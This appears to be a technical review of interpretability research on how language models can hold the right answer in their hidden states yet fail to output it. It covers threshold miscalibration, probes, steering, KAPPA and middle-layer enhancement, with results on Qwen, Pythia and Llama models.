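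This argument requires $U$ to have full column rank. Almost any matrix with more rows than columns does, but a developer could prevent it, for example by passing the state through a narrower layer first. The argument also requires arithmetic precise enough to preserve directions that $U$ barely stretches. The reader needs all the logits, but a public interface may return only the probabilities of a few top tokens. Even the full set of probabilities leaves out one number, because softmax gives the same result when every logit rises by the same amount. A reader with all the probabilities can still solve for $z$, unless some change to the state would raise every logit equally. Finally, the argument starts after normalisation, which discards the vector's length.

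The later steps discard information. Suppose the vocabulary has three tokens, YES, NO and MAYBE, with rows $(1,0)$, $(-1,0)$ and $(0,1)$. The final state is $(3,v)$, where $v$ is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one.

| What the reader gets | Value | Does it reveal $v$? |
|---|---|---|
| Final hidden state | $(3, v)$ | yes |
| All logits | $(3, -3, v)$ | yes |
| Candidate logits (YES and NO) | $(3, -3)$ | no |
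| Answer margin | 6 | no |
| Emitted token, if limited to YES or NO | YES | no |

Each candidate logit is the dot product of the hidden state with one row of $U$, so the candidate logits contain no information about the part of the hidden state that is orthogonal to all the candidates' rows. The answer margin is the difference between two logits, so it doesn't change when both shift by the same amount. The emitted token shows only which logit was largest.

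### A wrong answer with the right label in the logits

*Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (Ravulapalli and Chadha, 2026) gives an example in which only the last step fails. The label $Y$ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, the final state $Z$ equals the label, and the logits for the answers 0 and 1 are $(0, Z-2)$. The logits are $(0,-2)$ when the label is 0 and $(0,-1)$ when it is 1. The answer 0 always has the higher logit, so the model always answers 0 and is wrong half the time.

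On every one of these errors, a probe on the hidden state gives the right label, but so does checking whether the second logit is −1 or −2. The hidden state and the logits each carry 1 bit about the label, and the answer carries none. The margin of answer 0 over answer 1 is either 2 or 1, so a rule that answers 1 whenever the margin is below 1.5 would always be right.

A probe that beats the model's answers therefore doesn't show that the logits lack anything. The relevant quantity is what the state adds for someone who already has the candidate logits $S$:

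$$I(Y;Z\mid S)=H(Y\mid S)-H(Y\mid Z).$$

Ravulapalli and Chadha looked for such an advantage in Pythia-1.4B by training one linear decoder on the final state and another on the candidate logits, with the same labels, and comparing their log loss. Each prompt contained six pairs of a noun and an action word, distracting tokens, and a question about which action went with one of the nouns. There were 25 possible action words. The fully trained model got 193 of 250 test prompts wrong. On those errors, the two decoders' losses differed by 0.007 in favour of the logits, with a confidence interval from −0.179 to 0.162, so they found no advantage for the state.

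But the test was weak. On the errors, the state decoder was right 14.0% of the time and the logit decoder 18.1%, while picking one of the six listed actions at random would be right 16.7% of the time. The decoders had only 20 training examples for each action word, and the test prompts were worded differently. If neither decoder can extract the answer, their similar scores are weak evidence of which input holds it. Ravulapalli and Chadha conclude only that a gap between a probe's accuracy and the model's doesn't establish that the answer is lost in the final step.

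Some of the answers in this model seem to be lost by the final layer. Over the course of training, the probe on the best layer became more accurate than the probe on the final layer, and the gap was 32 percentage points by the end. In a separate run, a probe on a layer chosen in advance recovered the correct answer in 95% of the cases the model got wrong. Few of the 193 errors were near misses, since the correct action had the second-highest logit in only 43 of them.

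### A threshold in the wrong place

A real model behaved much like the two-logit example. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* tested Qwen3-0.6B, a 0.6-billion-parameter model, on 1,200 logic problems. Each problem gave premises and a conclusion, and the model had to answer YES or NO to whether the conclusion followed. Half the conclusions were valid. The others differed from a valid one by a single edit, usually an added or removed negation.

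The model answered YES every time, so its accuracy was exactly 50%. It answers NO only when the margin of YES over NO is negative, and all 1,200 margins were positive, with a mean 4.6 standard deviations above zero. Yet the margin tended to be larger for valid conclusions, with an AUC of 0.887. A linear probe on layer 18 had an AUC of 0.964. The problems came from 30 proof structures, and the researchers always tested the probe on a structure it had not been trained on.

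They then fitted one number, a new threshold for the margin, on 29 structures and tested it on the thirtieth. Answering YES only when the margin exceeded about 2.93 raised accuracy to 81.0%. Setting the threshold at the median margin worked equally well without labels, but it requires knowing that half the conclusions are valid. Estimating the threshold from prompts with placeholder text gave an accuracy of only 55.9%.

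If the margins of valid and invalid conclusions follow bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.887 allows an accuracy of about 80% at the best threshold. The new threshold therefore recovered almost all the information in the margin. The probe was right 89.8% of the time, so some of the information in layer 18 did not reach the margin.

The researchers repeated the test on larger models of the same family:

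| | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of free answers (%) | 50.0 | 93.2 | 84.8 |
| Accuracy when choosing the higher of the two logits (%) | 50.0 | 92.3 | 94.3 |
| Accuracy with a fitted threshold (%) | 81.0 | 92.7 | 94.2 |
| AUC of the margin | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| AUC of the probe | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |

The largest model's free answers were worse than the middle one's because 113 of its 1,200 responses contained neither YES nor NO. Choosing whichever of YES and NO has the higher logit avoids this problem, and the fitted threshold then gives no further improvement. The probe's lead over the margin shrank to about 0.01. The probe was right on 63% of the 82 problems that Qwen3-4B got wrong, but it was wrong on about 30 that the model got right.

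The offset depended on the prompt. Across 90 combinations of model, phrasing, answer words and option order, accuracy fell as the average margin moved away from zero, with a rank correlation of −0.93. This is partly because any model whose margins all lie on one side of zero scores 50% on a balanced test. But within each model, the margin's AUC varied two to eight times less than accuracy did, so wording mostly shifted the margins without changing how well they ranked the conclusions. A threshold fitted on one phrasing therefore worked less well on phrasings with a different offset. Qwen3-0.6B already had margins 2.6 standard deviations above zero before it was trained to follow instructions, so the offset did not come from that training.

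Worked examples in the prompt had nearly the same effect as the fitted threshold. With four solved problems ahead of the question, the average margin fell from 4.64 to 0.01 standard deviations above zero, and accuracy rose to 81.9%. The examples reordered the problems somewhat, since the rank correlation between margins with and without them was 0.79. But the new order separated valid from invalid conclusions only slightly better, with an AUC of 0.893 compared with 0.880. Letting the model write up to 2,048 tokens of reasoning raised accuracy to 90.2%, more than any threshold on the original margin could achieve, presumably because the model did additional computation as it wrote.

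### Miscalibration, misalignment and absence

When a model's answers are no better than chance, the researchers distinguish three possible failures by comparing the margin with a probe. In miscalibration, the margin ranks the cases well but its values fall on one side of the threshold, as in the example from Ravulapalli and Chadha. Moving the threshold fixes this failure but not the other two. In misalignment, the probe separates the cases well but the margin does not, as in the three-token example, where $v$ lies in a direction that does not affect the margin. In absence, neither the probe nor the margin separates the cases.

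If the label is readable in the final state, the full logits also contain it, so the researchers' claim that repairing misalignment requires access to the hidden states is too strong. In the three-token example, the label can be read from the MAYBE logit. The claim is more plausible for labels that are readable only in a middle layer. A finding that a label is absent is also provisional, because it applies only to linear readers.

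One result fits none of the three. When Qwen3-4B had to reply "B" for a valid conclusion and "A" otherwise, its margin ranked the problems almost perfectly backwards under one order of the options (AUC 0.03). Swapping the two answers would fix this without access to the hidden states, but no change of threshold would.

A maze task tested whether comparing the margin with the hidden-state probe correctly shows an absence of information when the hidden state contains little. An ant starts at the origin of a grid and makes a series of moves, and the model judges a proposed final position. Every false position was the true end point of another route, so the position alone gave no clue, and a probe given only the position had an AUC of 0.500. Qwen3-0.6B again answered YES every time. For routes of four to six moves, the AUC was 0.54 for the margin and 0.58 for the hidden-state probe. For routes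 of two or three moves, it was 0.587 for the margin and 0.704 for the probe.

The results on the short routes fit poorly with the researchers' main claim, that most of what probes detect is already in the margin. On the logic problems, the margin's AUC was 0.387 above guessing and the probe's was 0.464. On the short routes, the figures were 0.087 and 0.204, so the margin had less than half of the probe's advantage over guessing, and no choice of threshold could recover the rest.

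The logic problems were also partly solvable without the premises. A probe given only the conclusion had an AUC of 0.817, perhaps because an added negation often makes a sentence less plausible. When the false conclusion used the same words with the roles swapped, its AUC fell to 0.592, while the probe with access to the premises still reached 0.915. The hidden states therefore reflected whether the conclusion followed, though less well than the overall AUC of 0.964 suggests.

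The researchers had also tried the more usual set-up, in which a model writes its own conclusion and a probe predicts whether it is right. There, the text of the answer was enough to predict correctness without the hidden states. For Qwen3-4B, ten features of the text, such as length and completeness, had an AUC of 0.947 under strict grading, compared with 0.818 for the hidden states. Most wrong answers were fragments or half-finished conclusions, which a reader could recognise without a probe. Even before the model wrote anything, four measures of a problem's difficulty predicted success better than any probe did.

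These findings justify checking the margin before concluding that a model has hidden knowledge, but they don't explain every reported gap. A misplaced threshold can't explain the gap in *Inside-Out*, because the ranking of answers to a single question doesn't depend on a threshold.

### Available and used information

Karim, Sheaib and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Deficits in Language Models*, studied errors that a single threshold would be unlikely to repair. A prompt assigns a word to each of two keys, such as "apple" to KEY1 and "banana" to KEY2, with hundreds of filler tokens after each. It then asks for the value of KEY1. The filler repeats the wrong word twelve times. They call the information that the final state $Z$ carries about the right word $Y$ available, and the information that the model's chosen word $\hat Y$ carries about it used. Routing efficiency is the ratio

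$$\eta=\frac{I(Y;\hat Y)}{I(Y;Z)}.$$

With 256 filler tokens, Qwen2.5-3B ranked the right word first among about 50 candidates in 25.5% of prompts. When it output a wrong candidate, a linear probe on the final layer picked the right one 73.9% of the time, compared with 2% for guessing. If the map from the final hidden state to the logits has full column rank, the full logits also contain the information the probe used, so in these cases the answer is lost after the logits are computed.

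A low routing efficiency doesn't establish this by itself. It is zero in the two-logit example, even though the candidate logits reveal the label. Karim and colleagues compared the probe with the model's choice, but not with a classifier trained on the logits. A fixed threshold would help little, because the tempting wrong word changes from prompt to prompt. But a trained classifier might learn a more flexible rule, such as giving less weight to the top word when another word scores nearly as high.

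Low accuracy also isn't enough to show that a model uses little information. Fano's inequality gives only a lower bound on the information used, here 0.65 bits out of a possible 5.6. Answers that are wrong in a consistent way can still carry a lot of information, as Qwen3-4B's reversed "A" and "B" margins show.

With 512 filler tokens, the probe picked the right word in only 39.0% of the errors. The final state held less readable information, so part of the loss happened before it. When Karim and colleagues restated the correct pair every 128 tokens, accuracy at 1,024 filler tokens rose from 0 out of 400 to 399 out of 400. Restating the pair works well for someone who knows which statement matters, but it supplies the answer again instead of recovering it from the hidden states.

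They also concluded from patching that late feed-forward blocks corrupt the answer, because copying these blocks' outputs from successful runs into failed ones often moved the margin further from the right word. But this result is evidence against their conclusion, since the copied outputs should have helped if the blocks were causing the errors.

Dai, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *From Representation to Readout*, compare readable and used information at every layer. Their decodable score estimates how much information about the next token linear probes can use. Their used score replaces the trained probe with the logit lens, and the readout accessibility gap is the decodable score minus the used score. They applied these measures to membership signals, signs that a text was in a model's training data.

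Ordinary fine-tuning on mathematics problems changed both the decodable score and the used score differently for training problems than for other problems. Reinforcement learning designed to expose training data mainly changed the used score. It lowered this score for all problems, but in one version the drop at the final layer was 0.18 to 0.20 nats smaller for training problems. There was no comparable difference in the decodable score.

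The gap does not measure what the output map loses. At the final layer, the output map is a linear readout, so the best linear probe must do at least as well, and a negative gap only means that the trained probe was worse than the best one. Dai and colleagues expect negative values there and advise against interpreting them. In early layers, the logit lens fails partly because the hidden states have a different format from those at the final layer. In patching experiments on olympiad problems, the effect of the reinforcement learning appeared between layers 8 and 20, well before the output map.

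Dai and colleagues looked for a direction that would reproduce the effect when added to the hidden states, but found no stable one. Directions estimated from different samples of the data had an average cosine similarity of only 0.44 to 0.54, compared with 0.96 for ordinary fine-tuning.

### Steering towards the probe's answer

On the task with nouns and actions, steering worked better. Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari (2026), in *Legible Failures*, trained a probe on one layer and compared its answer with the model's. When the two answers differed, the researchers added a vector to the hidden state at the last position, pointing from the average state for the model's answer towards the average state for the probe's. The vector's norm was half that of the hidden state. The later layers then continued from the edited state.

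Steering raised accuracy in all eight models, by 4 to 43 percentage points and by 16.8 on average. It also made some correct answers wrong, because the probe was sometimes wrong when the model was right. Between 64% and 97% of correct answers stayed correct, depending on the model. Steering toward the true answer corrected nearly all the errors in some models but only 18% in DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, so even a perfect probe would have helped that model little.

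Ravulapalli and Chadha repeated the procedure on Pythia-1.4B at several stages of its training. In the fully trained model, steering towards the probe's answer corrected 174 of 271 errors and raised accuracy on all 400 test prompts from 32.3% to 75.3%. Steering with a random vector of the same length corrected 21 errors, and steering towards the true answer corrected 241.

Much earlier in training, steering towards the true answer repaired 239 of 298 errors, but steering towards the probe's answer repaired only 56. The later layers could therefore already respond to the right vector. Steering towards the probe's answer may help more later in training mostly because the probe's answers improve, but Ravulapalli and Chadha can't use the stored totals to separate this from a change in how the model responds.

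These experiments don't show that the unedited model uses the chosen direction, or where its own computation goes wrong. For getting right answers, an obvious alternative to steering is to report the probe's answer directly.

The hidden states were less useful for detecting errors. Ravulapalli and colleagues built a score from the probe's confidence and whether the probe's answer agreed with the model's. The score's AUC was 0.079 higher than that of the margin between the model's top two answers. It was only 0.025 higher than that of the entropy of the model's output probabilities, and the confidence interval for this second difference included zero.

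### Realigning multiple-choice answers

A model may need more than one threshold when a question has several options. In *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions*, a knowledge probe predicts the correct option, and its lead over the model's own answers varied widely between tests. For Llama 3.1 8B, the lead was 19.6 percentage points on questions about common misconceptions and 29.3 on questions that invite age stereotypes. On four of the five tests of knowledge, it was between −0.6 and 0.2 points.

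The researchers treat the weights of this probe as one set of directions in the hidden state, and the weights of the probe that predicts the model's choice as another. In the middle layers the average angle between the two sets was 60° to 80°, and in the late layers it approached 90°, close to the value for random directions. Their method, KAPPA, edits the hidden state so that its coordinates along the prediction directions match its coordinates along the knowledge directions, while changing other directions as little as possible. If the columns of $W_K$ and $W_P$ are the knowledge and prediction directions, and we leave out the probes' constants, the smallest such edit is

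$$z'=z+W_P\,(W_P^\top W_P)^{-1}\left(W_K^\top z-W_P^\top z\right).$$

Suppose a positive first coordinate makes the model answer YES, and a positive second coordinate signals that YES is correct. In the state $(3,-1)$, the model answers YES although the second coordinate indicates that NO is correct. The edit copies the second coordinate into the first, giving $(-1,-1)$, so the model answers NO. The researchers report that KAPPA improved accuracy more than existing methods of this kind did, and that the directions partly transferred to free-form answers.

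An angle near 90° is weaker evidence of misalignment than it sounds, because almost any two directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly perpendicular, and hidden states can still vary along both together. A second measure, which compares the hidden states after projecting them onto each set of directions, stayed well above its value for random directions.

Part of the gap also looks like miscalibration. In the stereotype tests, the right answer to about half the questions is that the text doesn't give enough information. Llama chose this option only 13% to 27% of the time, while the probe chose it 38% to 51% of the time. Adding a fixed amount to Llama's score for that option might close much of the gap without changing the hidden states.

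### Strengthening a middle layer

When the answer can be any word, there is no single threshold to adjust. In *Exploiting Contextual Knowledge in LLMs through V-usable Information based Layer Enhancement*, Yuan, Yang and colleagues (2025) studied prompts whose context contradicts what a model learned in training. For example, the context may point to "Google" while the model still answers "Apple". They used the logit lens to read each layer and found that, in Llama models, usable information about the context's answer generally peaked before the last layer.

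Yuan and colleagues address this by multiplying the hidden state at one layer by a constant, in this case 5. For Llama2-7B, doing so raised the share of answers that matched the context from 54.3% to 75.0%. The gain came almost entirely from contexts whose answer the model would not have given on its own, where the share rose from 42.5% to 69.6%. They chose the layer using 500 labelled examples, but a method that needed no labels picked the same layer for this model.

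The effect probably arises because each block in a Llama model normalises its input before processing it. The next block therefore adds about as much as before, but to a state that is now five times as long, so the final state stays closer to the strengthened layer's. Applying the output map directly to the best middle layer gave 70.8%, most of the same improvement, which suggests that the later layers had been suppressing the context's answer.

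Context-aware decoding recovered some of this from the output alone. It runs the model with and without the context and favours the tokens that the context makes more likely. It reached 63.7%, achieving a little under half of the gain from strengthening a layer. Combining the two methods gave 75.7%, barely more than strengthening the layer alone.

In these tests, an answer counts as right if it matches the context, even when the context is false. When late layers replace "Google" with "Apple", this counts as losing the answer, but the same computation would correct the error if the context were mistaken. On ordinary questions, where context and training rarely conflict, strengthening a layer raised Llama2-7B's score only from 75.8% to 78.2%.
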